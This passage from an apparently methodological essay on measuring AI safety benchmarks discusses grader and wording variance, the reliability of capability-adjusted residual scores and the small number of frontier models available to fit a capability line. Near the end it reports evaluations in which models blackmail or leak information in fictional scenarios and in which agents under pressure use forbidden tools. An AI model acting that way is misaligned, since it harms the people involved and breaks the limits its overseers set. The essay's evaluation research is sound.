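| 1 wording, 3 graders | 43.8 | 62.0 | 20.8 | 16.7 | 143.3 | 61% |
| 3 wordings, 3 graders | 43.8 | 20.7 | 20.8 | 16.7 | 102.0 | 51% |

Using three wordings and three graders cuts the standard error by 49%, which matches Messing's projection, but costs nine times as much as the simplest design. Unlimited items would cut the error by only 10%. Using all five wordings, three graders and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as the simplest design and reduce the error by only about another 5%.

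The table also shows why the figure of less than 0.5% for wording can mislead. With one wording and one grader, the largest error comes from how that grader happens to react to that wording. This error looked small in the pilot because Messing had averaged over 15 combinations. An evaluator who concluded that wording didn't matter, and so used one wording and one grader, would have the full error in their results.

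Few evaluators can multiply their costs by nine, but Messing calculated that using fewer items and more graders would lower the standard error by 9% for the same cost as the simplest design. The exact shares of variance are uncertain because the pilot had only three graders and 36 requests. Still, the three terms involving graders made up 73% of the variance with all three graders, and 68 to 83% with any two.

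### Errors that matter for rankings

Strictness that a grader applies equally to all models doesn't affect their rankings, and neither does a change of wording that shifts the grader's scores equally for all models. These two effects together made up 56% of the variance in the AILuminate average, so the 49% reduction applies to the safe rate and not to the gaps between models.

Rankings depend on whether graders favour particular models, which Messing's analysis does not estimate separately. If a grader favoured GPT-5.1's style, this bias would appear as many disagreements over single items. The formula would average these disagreements out over 141 items as if they were independent, even though they would all shift GPT-5.1's score in the same direction.

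A pilot for a residual safety score therefore needs several models and a separate model-by-grader term, like the one in Anand's study. Even well below the single-grader limit, adding a second grader can cost less than adding questions. On AlpacaEval 2, one grader would need 153 questions to match two graders with 30. Using one grader would therefore require 153 scores per model instead of 60, and each model would have to write about five times as many answers.

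### When more items are the best purchase

The general-knowledge test MMLU is multiple-choice, so it needs no AI grader. In Messing's data from 200 questions and three models, differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance in average accuracy. Another 10.5% came from which questions were hard varying from model to model. Wording mattered little, so adding questions was clearly the best use of the testing budget.

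Messing compared three ways of dividing the same number of calls. The first asked each question three times, the second asked as many different questions as possible, and the third followed a design study based on a 30-question pilot. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as following the design study. The design study also recommended new questions at first, so following it did no better than the second approach until both had used all 200 questions. After that, the second approach stopped improving, while the third switched to new wordings and eventually halved the error.

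An evaluator who can generate fresh questions will never run out of them, but at some point the money will be better spent elsewhere. If every model answered the same questions, most of the 80% would cancel out when ranking them. The 10.5% would remain, but more questions would reduce it.

### Spreading tasks across benchmarks

Testing AI agents has an extra cost because each task can take many steps and each model needs a harness. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) applied a design study to nine agent benchmarks, using 29,923 runs of 54 models in 13 harnesses. They treated the same model at different reasoning settings as separate models.

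Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 on every benchmark for ranking fixed combinations of model and harness. It was lower for ranking the models themselves, from 0.15 to 0.84, because a model's advantage in one harness then counted as error. Unlimited tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, it would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153.

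Hardy and colleagues then asked how to divide a fixed number of tasks among benchmarks. For N tasks in total, the error has three parts:

Error variance = harness part / harnesses + benchmark part / benchmarks + task part / N

Spreading the tasks over more benchmarks shrinks the middle part and leaves the others unchanged. With the same number of tasks, the predicted reliability was about 0.44 for one benchmark and 0.75 for nine. Reaching about 0.71 would take roughly 14 tasks from each benchmark and cost \$8,144, compared with more than \$47,000 for running all nine in full.

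These predictions are rough because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. For Online-Mind2Web, the estimated agreement between rankings from different harnesses was 0.15, with a 95% interval from almost 0 to 0.58. The researchers' pooled model estimates matched the rankings on four other benchmarks better than a simple average of scores did (0.79 against 0.46, where 1 is a perfect match), though each comparison had only 6 to 20 models.

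All nine benchmarks measure capability. A safety evaluator could spread items over several hazards in the same way, but this would improve only a ranking of average safety across them. Someone worried about one hazard would need to spend the budget on that hazard.

### A worked budget

The following example is invented. Suppose the true variance between models is 1, and a pilot gives these estimates of the variances that can change their ranking:

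- 25 for each item
- 0.10 for model by wording
- 0.15 for model by grader
- 1.0 for model by item family

With the general error formula, reliability is 1 / (1 + total error):

| Design | Items | Wordings | Graders | Families | Total error | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 items, 1 wording, 1 grader, 20 families | 25/25 = 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1/20 = 0.05 | 1.30 | 0.43 |
| 500 items, otherwise the same | 25/500 = 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
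| Unlimited items, otherwise the same | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| 500 items, 5 wordings, 3 graders, 100 families | 0.05 | 0.10/5 = 0.02 | 0.15/3 = 0.05 | 1/100 = 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 |

Going from 25 items to 500 is well worth the money. At 500, items account for only 0.05 of the error, so an unlimited supply could remove at most that much. Using two graders instead of one would remove 0.075, a second wording would remove 0.05, and twenty more families would remove 0.025.

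No single change would raise the 500-item test's reliability from 0.74 to 0.88. Adding two graders would raise it to 0.80, adding four wordings to 0.79, and adding 80 families to 0.76. The evaluator has to reduce all three errors, but can do so without collecting more responses. Each of the 100 families could supply five items, one in each wording, so every model would still answer 500 items. If all three graders scored every response, the number of grades per model would rise from 500 to 1,500. If the graders split the responses among themselves, it would stay at 500, and the main extra cost would be writing the new families.

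Adding items becomes useful again once the other errors are small. Going from 500 items to 5,000 would raise reliability from 0.74 to 0.77 in the original design, but from 0.88 to 0.92 in the broader one.

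## How subtracting capability magnifies measurement error

The best design in the worked budget had a reliability of 0.88, but that figure is for the raw safety score, S. The residual, R = S − (a + bC), is what remains after subtracting the score predicted from each model's capability, C. This subtraction removes the differences in safety that go with capability, which may be most of the real differences between models, but leaves nearly all the error.

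### Smaller differences, almost the same error

In the worked budget, error variance was 0.30 even with unlimited items, against a true variance of 1, so reliability was 0.77. If the true correlation between safety and capability is 0.8, capability accounts for 0.8² = 0.64 of the true variance, and subtracting it leaves 0.36. The error variance is still 0.30, so reliability falls to 0.36/0.66, or about 0.55.

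Errors in the capability index lower this slightly further. To include them, suppose S and C are each scaled to a variance of 1. The slope of the capability line then equals their observed correlation, r. Let s and c be their reliabilities.

1. The line explains r² of the variance in S, so the residuals have a variance of 1 − r².
2. The error in S has a variance of 1 − s. The error in C has a variance of 1 − c, and multiplying C by the slope turns this into r²(1 − c).
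3. If the two errors are unrelated, they add up to (1 − s) + r²(1 − c). Subtracting this from 1 − r² leaves s − r²(2 − c) for the real differences.

The reliability is the real part divided by the whole:

Reliability of the residual = (s − r²(2 − c)) / (1 − r²)

Measurement error also weakens the observed correlation. If the true correlation is 0.8, then r² = 0.64sc.

A value of 0.98 for c is realistic for a broad index. Ren and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.675 between capability benchmarks. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of m such benchmarks has a reliability of 0.675m / (1 + 0.675(m − 1)), which is 0.96 for 12 benchmarks and 0.98 for 25.

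With unlimited items, s is 0.769 and r² is 0.482, so the residual's reliability is (0.769 − 0.482 × 1.02) / (1 − 0.482), or 0.54. The table gives the same calculation for all four designs in the budget. Its last column shows the chance that the residuals put two randomly chosen models in the right order, assuming normal distributions, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Design | Reliability of safety score | Reliability of residual | Pairs in the right order |
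|---|---|---|---|
| 25 items, 1 wording, 1 grader, 20 families | 0.43 | 0.22 | 65% |
| 500 items, otherwise the same | 0.74 | 0.50 | 75% |
| Unlimited items, otherwise the same | 0.77 | 0.54 | 76% |
| 500 items, 5 wordings, 3 graders, 100 families | 0.88 | 0.72 | 82% |

An evaluator with unlimited items, one wording and one grader would therefore get a fairly reliable safety score but a residual of only mediocre reliability. The broader design does much better with only 500 items. These figures also assume that the evaluator knows the capability line exactly, which is optimistic when the line is fitted to only a few dozen models.

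Subtracting capability hardly changes the measurement error in points. A five-point gap between two equally capable models is as convincing in the residuals as in the raw scores. But residuals are closer together than raw scores, so an error of the same size changes more of the rankings.

### The dispute over gain scores

Psychologists ran into this problem when they tried to measure learning by subtracting a first test score from a second. A student who was unlucky on the first test would seem to have learned a lot. In the 1950s, some researchers turned to the residual gain, which is the difference between a person's second score and the score predicted from the first. A residual safety score is calculated the same way, with capability in place of the first test score.

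Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"*, worked out better formulas for both kinds of score but advised researchers to avoid using such scores for most purposes. They argued that a residual is not a corrected measure of gain, because it usually discards some real change. Subtracting the capability line likewise discards real improvements in safety, so a model's users should care about S.

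Cronbach and Furby thought residuals were mainly useful for picking out people who had done better or worse than expected. Even for this, they found it very hard to rule out luck. A high residual could mean that the first score was too low, that the second was too high, or that the person had some advantage the first test did not measure.

Williams and Zimmerman later argued, in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?* (1996), that textbooks had made gain scores look less reliable than they were. The usual tables varied the reliability of the two tests while keeping their observed correlation fixed. But more reliable tests also correlate more strongly, so it makes more sense to fix the correlation between true scores. In one of their examples, where that correlation is 0.20, raising the reliability of both tests from 0.30 to 0.75 raises the gain score's reliability from 0.25 to 0.70.

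The calculations above follow this advice by fixing the true correlation at 0.8. If r² had stayed at 0.482 for the 25-item test, the formula would have given a negative reliability, which is impossible.

Williams and Zimmerman also stressed that reliability depends on the people tested as well as the test, and the same is true of AI models. If a group of developers differed so much in their safety training that the true variance left after subtraction was 0.72 instead of 0.36, the residuals would have a reliability of about 0.7 with unlimited items. Among models with very similar safety training, the same test could be almost useless for ranking them by their residuals.

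### Errors that both tests share

The formula assumes that errors in the safety score are unrelated to errors in the capability index. They may be related if an evaluator runs both tests in the same harness. Cronbach and Furby called two scores "linked" when they came from one sitting or one observer. Linked scores usually correlate more strongly than independent ones, but linking can also lower the correlation. For example, if a psychologist measures reading speed and comprehension on the same passage, a person who reads faster may understand less.

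To include shared errors, let k be the covariance between the two errors on the scales used above. The formula becomes:

Reliability of the residual = (s − r²(2 − c) + 2rk) / (1 − r²)

When k is positive, the errors partly cancel in the subtraction. Williams and Zimmerman found the same effect for simple gains. In the example with unlimited items, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors would raise the residual's reliability from 0.54 to 0.59, and a correlation of −0.5 would lower it to 0.50.

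The effect on a single model can be larger. Ash, one of the three invented models from earlier, has a capability of 40 and a safety score of 56, and the capability line is 30 + 0.5C. Suppose the harness affects only Ash, so the line stays where it is:

| Effect of the harness on Ash | C | S | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 56 | +6 |
| Lowers C by 4 and S by 2 | 36 | 54 | +6 |
| Lowers both by 4 | 36 | 52 | +4 |
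| Lowers only S by 4 | 40 | 52 | +2 |
| Raises C by 4 and lowers S by 4 | 44 | 52 | 0 |

The error cancels completely only if the harness changes S by half as much as it changes C, because the slope of the line is one half. The result in the last row could occur if a harness helps an agent finish more of its tasks, including the harmful ones. Using one harness for both tests therefore doesn't guarantee a better residual.

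Shared errors can also make safety and capability seem more closely related than they are. Researchers often estimate a true correlation by dividing the observed one by √(sc), which assumes the errors are unrelated. A correction in Nimon (2013), in *Convergent Validity of Variables Residualized by a Single Covariate*, implies that this estimate is too high by 0.2 when both tests have a reliability of 0.5 and their errors correlate at 0.2. In simulations that Nimon reviews, a larger sample does not reduce this error. In the example with unlimited items, where both tests are more reliable, an error correlation of 0.5 would raise the estimate only from 0.80 to 0.84.

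### Capability that stays in the residual

Errors in the capability index also leave some capability in the residual. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming-pool deaths over 120 summer days. The two had a correlation of 0.49 because hot weather increases both. Controlling for the recorded temperature removed the relationship (−0.02), but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, left a correlation of 0.33. The ratings captured only part of the effect of temperature, and the rest still contributed to the correlation.

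With a residual safety score, the same problem appears as a capability line that is too flat. Random errors spread the models' measured capabilities more widely than their true capabilities. The same differences in safety then stretch over a wider range of C, which lowers the slope:

Measured slope = true slope × c

Suppose the true line is 30 + 0.5C, the models used to fit it have an average capability of 60, and the index measures Ash, Beech and Cedar correctly. The flatter line still passes through the average, so it predicts too much safety for weak models and too little for strong ones:

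| Benchmarks in the index | c | Slope | Ash (C = 40) | Beech (C = 60) | Cedar (C = 80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 1 | 0.50 | +6.0 | −3.0 | +1.0 |
| 12 | 0.96 | 0.48 | +5.6 | −3.0 | +1.4 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.43 | +4.6 | −3.0 | +2.4 |
| 1 | 0.675 | 0.34 | +2.8 | −3.0 | +4.3 |

With a single benchmark as the control, Cedar overtakes Ash only because Cedar is more capable. A broad index is a better control because it nearly eliminates this problem.

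The reliability formula counts the leftover capability as real variance, because models do differ in capability. With a true correlation of 0.8 and one benchmark as the control, leftover capability would make up about 16% of that variance. Plotting the residuals against the index would not reveal it, since a fitted line always leaves residuals uncorrelated with the measured C. An evaluator could instead compare the residuals with a capability benchmark outside the index.

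Teacher value-added has the same weakness. Koedel and colleagues report that the coefficient on a student's earlier score is typically 0.6 to 0.8 when researchers do not adjust for measurement error. They warn that a coefficient weakened by this error can under-correct for differences between classes, so teachers with strong students get some credit for those students' earlier learning. They describe the opposite problem, over-correction, for the two-step method.

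Errors in individual students' earlier scores also affect the teacher's score. Suppose a student was ill for last year's test and scored 10 points too low. The rule in the earlier example predicts this year's score as 10 points plus 0.8 times last year's, so the student's prediction is 8 points too low, and the teacher gets credit for the student's recovery. In a class of 25, that adds only 0.3 points to the teacher's average, and another student's lucky score last year may cancel it. An AI model has just one capability score, so an error in it isn't averaged out. If that score is 4 points too low and the slope is 0.5, the model's residual is 2 points too high.

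More data can make the capability left in a residual score more misleading. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often researchers would find a statistically significant effect that did not exist, which should happen 5% of the time. With 30 people, strong correlations and a reliability of 0.4, the rate was 12%. With 3,000 people it was 48%, even with correlations half as strong. Large samples reduce the random noise that would otherwise hide the leftover effect.

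For residual safety scores, the sample is the set of models, which is usually small. An evaluator might ask whether companies that publish safety policies have models with higher residuals. If those companies also make more capable models, the capability left in the residuals would favour them, although with 30 models this would only occasionally produce a significant result. Adding safety items would make such a false positive somewhat more likely, because it would reduce the noise in S without correcting the slope.

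Westfall and Yarkoni recommend statistical models that allow for unreliability. If researchers don't know how reliable a control is, they should repeat the analysis with a range of assumed values and see whether the conclusion changes. For the capability line, they would divide the measured slope by each plausible value of c. In the last row of the table, where the measured slope is 0.34, Ash ranks above Cedar if c is less than 0.9 and below it if c is higher. An evaluator who knew only that c was between 0.8 and 0.95 could not tell which model had the higher residual.

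### Choosing a capability index

Even an index without random errors might measure the wrong kind of capability. Suppose a model with a safety score of 62 is good at science questions but poor at using software tools. An index that emphasizes science puts its capability at 70, and one that emphasizes tool use puts it at 50. If the predicted safety score is 30 + 0.5C for both indexes, where C is capability, the model's residual is −3 with the first and +7 with the second.

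Different controls can look interchangeable when they are not. As a second control, Ren and colleagues used training compute, the computing power that went into training each model. It correlated with MT-Bench at 79.8% and with Chatbot Arena at 61.5%, each within about a point of the figure for their capability score. But this does not mean that the two controls would give a model the same residual. If two indices each correlate at r with safety and at q with each other, their residuals correlate at:

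(1 − r²(2 − q)) / (1 − r²)

This is the reliability formula with s = 1 and q in place of c. The table gives some values, using 0.675 for two single benchmarks and 0.9 for two broader indices:

| Correlation of safety with each index | Agreement of residuals if q = 0.9 | Agreement of residuals if q = 0.675 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 0.6 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.42 |

Fresh items would make the disagreement between the two sets of residuals more obvious. In the bottom right cell, the residuals correlate at 0.42 when the safety score has no error. If the safety score came from the 25-item test, they would correlate at about 0.87, because both sets would contain the same errors from that score. An evaluator with a short test might therefore conclude that the choice of index hardly matters, then find with a longer test that it matters a great deal.

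The right index depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Subtracting the effect of training compute shows whether a model is safer than others trained with similar resources, so a developer with more efficient training methods may get a higher residual. Subtracting the effect of a capability index shows whether a model is safer than others that can do similar things. For a safety test of AI agents, that index should probably include skill with tools, since a model may fail to do harm only because it can't use them.

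Cronbach and Furby advised researchers to predict the second score from everything they knew beforehand, not just one earlier test. If the sample was too small to estimate all those effects, they suggested using the first principal component or the first few. Ren and colleagues' capability score is a first principal component, but it leaves out nearly 30% of the variation in their models' benchmark results. If some of that variation affects safety, its effect stays in the residual.

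It can also be hard to say what a residual measures. Nimon describes an earlier study with Robin Henson in which people answered a depression questionnaire twice. The second score correlated with four related scales at 0.65, 0.77, 0.75 and 0.37. The residual, which is the second score minus what the first score predicted, correlated with them at only 0.33, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.17. Nimon and Henson concluded that the residual measured something different from depression. Some of the drop could also come from measurement error, which their analysis did not include. An evaluator could similarly check whether residuals from one safety test predict behaviour on another.

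### When safety and capability are weakly related

Subtraction does little damage if safety and capability are nearly independent. When r is 0, the formula reduces to s, the reliability of the safety score itself. The table shows the residual's reliability for other true correlations, again with c = 0.98:

| True correlation | 25 items | Unlimited items | Broader design with 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|
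| 0 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.57 |

This is a good defence of residuals on tests of discrimination or resistance to human-written jailbreaks, which had fairly weak correlations with capability in Ren and colleagues' data. It does not help with sycophancy, where the correlation was strong but negative, because the formula uses r², so the sign makes no difference. There is also less reason to subtract capability when the correlation is weak, because the residuals rank models in much the same order as the raw scores. The adjustment matters more when the correlation is strong, which is also when it magnifies measurement error most.

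A weak observed correlation can also come from a noisy safety test. Ren and colleagues count correlations below 40% as low. If the true correlation were 0.8 but the safety score had a reliability of 0.25, the observed correlation would be just under 0.4. An evaluator should therefore estimate the safety score's reliability, s, before deciding that a safety test is independent of capability. Fresh items help by removing one of the errors that can hide a strong relationship.

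### Reporting both scores

Cronbach and Furby thought it was usually better to analyse two variables separately than to combine them into one score with fixed weights. An evaluator can follow this advice by publishing each model's safety score and capability index side by side, each with a margin of error. Readers can then compare models of similar capability, or replace the index with one that suits their purpose. They can also see whether a high residual comes from a high safety score or a low capability score, which R alone does not show.

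Two columns give no single ranking, so a company can advertise whichever number makes it look better. They also don't avoid the problem of small differences, because comparing the safety scores of two equally capable models has the same error in S as comparing their residuals.

Residuals are still useful for choosing which models to investigate. Suppose a model scores 6 points above the capability line on a test whose residuals have a reliability of 0.54. Shrinking that residual toward the average, as with teachers' scores, gives a best estimate of 0.54 × 6, or about 3 points. The evaluator could then retest the model using new item families, wordings and graders. If she changed only the items, any favourable errors from the original wording and grader would raise the model's score again.

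## Too few frontier models to fit the capability line

The reliability figures for residuals were calculated as if the evaluator knew the capability line exactly. In practice, she has to estimate it from the models she has tested, and each model supplies only one point. Testing a model on ten thousand items gives the height of its point very precisely but doesn't add more points to the line fit. School districts don't have this problem, because they fit their prediction rules to thousands of students.

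### A correlation from 20 models

Suppose safety and capability correlate at 0.5 across 20 models. Statisticians usually find the margin of error for a correlation r with Fisher's transformation, which stretches the scale so that errors are close to normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

A correlation of 0.5 has a Fisher z of 0.549. With 20 models, the standard error of z is 1/√17, or 0.243, so its 95% interval runs from 0.074 to 1.025, which converts to correlations of 0.07 to 0.77. Capability could therefore explain anywhere from less than 1% to about 60% of the variance in safety, and the evaluator can't tell whether subtracting its effect will change the ranking a little or a lot. For the same correlation, the interval would be 0.34 to 0.63 with 100 models and 0.48 to 0.52 with 5,000 students.

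### How far off the line can be

A fitted line can be wrong in height and in slope. Let σ be the residual standard deviation, the typical distance of a model from the true line. With n models, the line's height at the average capability has a variance of σ²/n. The slope has a variance of σ² divided by the sum of the models' squared distances from the average. An error in the slope matters more further out, like a tilted see-saw that moves most at its ends. Adding the two parts gives the standard error of the line at capability C:

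Standard error = σ × √(1/n + (C − average C)² / sum of squared distances)

The quantity under the root is called leverage. If the evaluator measures capability in standard deviations, the sum of squared distances for 15 models is 14. For a model two standard deviations above the average, the leverage is 1/15 + 2²/14, or 0.35, and its square root is 0.59. The line's standard error at that point is 0.59 of the residual standard deviation. The table gives the same multiplier for other cases:

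| Points used to fit the line | At the average | 1 SD above | 2 SD above | 3 SD above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| 40 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Fresh items lower σ by removing sampling error, but σ also includes the real differences in safety between equally capable models, which no test can remove. Suppose those differences have a standard deviation of 4 points, pass rates are near 90%, and there are no other errors. An evaluator fits the line to 15 models and uses it for a new one, two standard deviations above their average:

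| Items per model | Error in the new model's score (points) | Error in the line (points) | Total error in its residual (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

With 10,000 items, almost all of the error comes from fitting the capability line. The 95% margin is about ±5 points, using a multiplier of 2.16 instead of 1.96 because there are so few models. Error bars based only on the items would be ±0.6 points.

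If the evaluator includes the new model when she fits the line, the model also pulls the line towards itself. If the model's leverage is 0.35, a 10-point rise in its safety score raises its predicted score by 3.5 points, so its residual rises by only 6.5. The residual therefore understates how unusually safe or unsafe a frontier model is for its capability.

### Why the newest model is usually the worst placed

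New frontier models tend to be the most capable, so they fall at the end of the line. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It scored four leading models of 2024 and early 2025 at 136.6 for o1-mini, 142.7 for o1, 144.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 147.1 for o3. In June 2026, the news site ProPakistani reported scores of 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 161 for Claude Fable 5. Lee later gave scores of 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 166 for GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch's published score for a model can change by a few points over time, so combining these lists is slightly imprecise.

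If an evaluator fitted a line to the first eight models, the line's standard error at GPT-6 Astra's score would be 0.60 of the residual standard deviation. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that two newer models have since overtaken GPT-6 Astra. If one of them scored five points above GPT-6 Astra, the standard error at its score would be 0.75 of the residual standard deviation.

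A model's residual becomes more certain once more capable models come out and the evaluator adds them to the fit. This can happen quickly, since Epoch AI reports that no model since GPT-4 has led the index for much more than three months. But a frontier model's residual is least certain when the model is new, which is when people most want to know whether it is unusually safe.

A narrow range of capability makes the problem much worse. If the evaluator used only the four 2026 models with scores from 160 to 164, the line's standard error at GPT-6 Astra's score would be 1.5 times the residual standard deviation, which would make the residual nearly useless. Halving the spread of capability doubles the standard error of the slope, and offsetting that takes about four times as many models.

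It also becomes harder to rank the models by capability. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for o1 and o3 are each about three points wide, almost as wide as the whole range of those four models. The ranking can also depend on the subject. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the overall index but three points behind it on software engineering.

A narrow range of capability also lowers the correlation. If safety and capability correlate at 0.8 across a wide range of models, they correlate at only about 0.32 in a group with a quarter of the spread in capability. An evaluator who tested only frontier models might wrongly conclude that safety hardly depends on capability, because her sample left out most of the variation in capability.

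### Two models that change the line

*ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models for use in education and published every score, so readers can fit the capability line and see how much it depends on individual models. Seven are general-purpose models. The other two, InnoSpark-235B and Safe-InnoSpark, are closely related education models with by far the lowest general capability scores, at 74.2 and 68.0. The next lowest was 83.2.

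With all nine models, the slope is −0.28, meaning that safety falls by 0.28 points for each extra point of capability. Without the InnoSpark models, the slope is −1.42. These are some of the residuals:

| Model | Capability | Safety | Residual, all nine models | Residual, seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 93.4 | 70.2 | −9.4 | −4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.9 | 78.5 | −1.6 | +1.6 |
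| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.5 | 89.7 | +8.7 | +8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4 | 76.6 | −5.0 | −8.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 83.2 | 89.5 | +7.0 | +0.3 |

These five models are unchanged between the two columns of residuals, but GLM-5.1 goes from much safer than predicted to average, Claude Opus 4.8 moves from below the line to above it, and GPT-5.4 replaces Gemini in last place. Safe-InnoSpark has a leverage of 0.60 in the nine-model fit, so the line depends heavily on that one model. DeepSeek V4 Flash hardly moves because its capability is close to the average of the seven general-purpose models.

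The safety test had 1,000 items. The evaluator could add 9,000 more of the same kind and still not know whether the InnoSpark models belong in the panel.

### Correlations that changed as the panel grew

Wang and colleagues saw several relationships weaken or disappear when they added models. They began with a small group and expanded it to 22 models and then, for some tests, to about 40. Their safety tests included AgentHarm, the test of harmful tasks, and R-Judge, in which a model judges whether agents' recorded actions were safe. For R-Judge, they mostly used specificity, the share of harmless records that a model correctly calls harmless.

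With seven models, R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety had a rank correlation of −0.64, which suggested that models that were good at recognising harmless behaviour were worse at refusing harmful tasks. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from those 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, which is about as often as would happen by chance if the scores were unrelated.

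The relationship between a safety score and capability changed in the same way as the one between those two safety tests. R-Judge specificity had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU, the general-knowledge test, across the first nine models, but only 0.16 across 20. An evaluator who had stopped at nine would have subtracted a strong capability effect that barely appeared in the larger group.

The scoring method also mattered. Across the same 20 models, R-Judge's official score, F1, correlated with MMLU at 0.76. F1 combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. It gives little credit for recognising harmless records, so a program that labelled every record unsafe would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

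The researchers also tested whether models would blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios. Mistral-Large did so in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%. Across 21 models, the correlation between capability and safety on this test was −0.44, so more capable models tended to behave worse. Wang and colleagues predicted that with more models the correlation would be between −0.20 and +0.25, with an interval that excluded −0.44. With 40 models the correlation was −0.16, but the interval was −0.54 to +0.22, which includes −0.44, so only the first half of the prediction held.

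Among the 19 added models alone, the correlation between capability and misbehaviour was +0.07. The estimated change was +0.27, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to +0.78, so even 40 models were too few to tell whether the correlation was different for newer models.

Noise from the items probably doesn't explain most of this. For each safety test with enough items to check, the researchers split the items into halves and correlated the models' scores on the two halves. After correcting for the shorter length of each half, the correlations were at least 0.96, even for AgentHarm, which had only 44 tasks. The correlation for the blackmail and leaking scenarios was lower, at 0.70, so new scenarios might have helped there.

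Wang and colleagues calculated that with 18 models, they had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.62 or stronger. Fisher's transformation gives the same figure. The true transformed correlation has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. With 18 models the standard error is 1/√15, so the transformed value is 0.72, which converts back to a correlation of 0.62. Having the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 would take about 85 models.

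Small panels can still reveal large effects. Across 19 models, safety on AgentHarm correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks after adjustment for capability (interval 0.17 to 0.97). Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so a strong link is expected. In one set of 20 models, capability correlated at +0.60 with success on ordinary customer-service tasks but at −0.41 with safety on the blackmail and leaking test. The interval for the difference between these two correlations excluded zero by a wide margin.

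### Different signs in different studies

Studies disagree even on whether more capable models are safer. Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*, gave AI agents a safe tool that always failed and a forbidden one that worked, then put them under growing pressure to finish the task. The share of scenarios in which a model used the forbidden tool ranged from 10.5% for o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Safety correlated at about 0.10 with the models' ratings from human voters, and the researchers concluded that capability and safety are largely unrelated.

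The evaluation used 5,874 tasks, and repeating it three times changed most scores by less than about a point. But it covered only 12 models, so the interval for the correlation runs from −0.50 to +0.64. The graph's caption seems to apply the 0.10 to unsafe behaviour, which would reverse the sign, but the interval is wide enough to include either sign.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *XL-SafetyBench*, tested ten frontier models with jailbreaks written for ten countries. Across 100 pairs of model and language, resistance to the attacks had a correlation of 0.47 with scores on a knowledge test in the same language. The confidence interval would be 0.30 to 0.61 if the pairs were independent, but they cover only ten models, and counting each model once widens it to −0.23 to +0.85. After Choi and colleagues removed each model's and each language's average, the correlation fell to 0.03. A model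 was hardly any safer in the languages it knew best, so most of the original correlation came from differences between the ten models or between the ten languages.

This table puts all the correlations in the same direction, so that a positive number means more capable models were safer:

| Study and test | Models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, safety in education | 9 | −0.35 | −0.82 to +0.41 |
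| Choi and colleagues, jailbreaks in ten countries | 10 | +0.47 | −0.23 to +0.85 |
| Sehwag and colleagues, forbidden tools | 12 | +0.10 | −0.50 to +0.64 |
| Wang and colleagues, blackmail and leaking | 40 | −0.16 | −0.54 to +0.22 |
| Wang and colleagues, jailbreaks | 41 | +0.34 | +0.03 to +0.60 |

The first three intervals come from Fisher's formula and the last two from repeatedly resampling the models. All five include a correlation of 0.1. The tests measure different behaviours, so the true correlations probably differ, as they did in Ren and colleagues' panel of 26 models, but these numbers alone can't establish that. An evaluator who applied a slope from one of these studies to another test would have little reason to trust even its sign.

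### Models from the same company

The intervals are also too narrow because they are calculated as if models were independent. Models from one company often share training data, safety training and parts of their code. If a company's methods make its models unusually cautious, its points will tend to lie above the line.

Related models reduce the effective number of points, just as related items reduce the effective number of items. On Wang and colleagues' blackmail and leaking test, the company's share of the remaining variation suggests that models from the same company correlate at about 0.34. At that correlation, the 40 models from 12 companies estimate the line's height about as precisely as 22 unrelated models would. The slope loses less precision when each company has both weak and strong models than when each company's models are all about equally capable.

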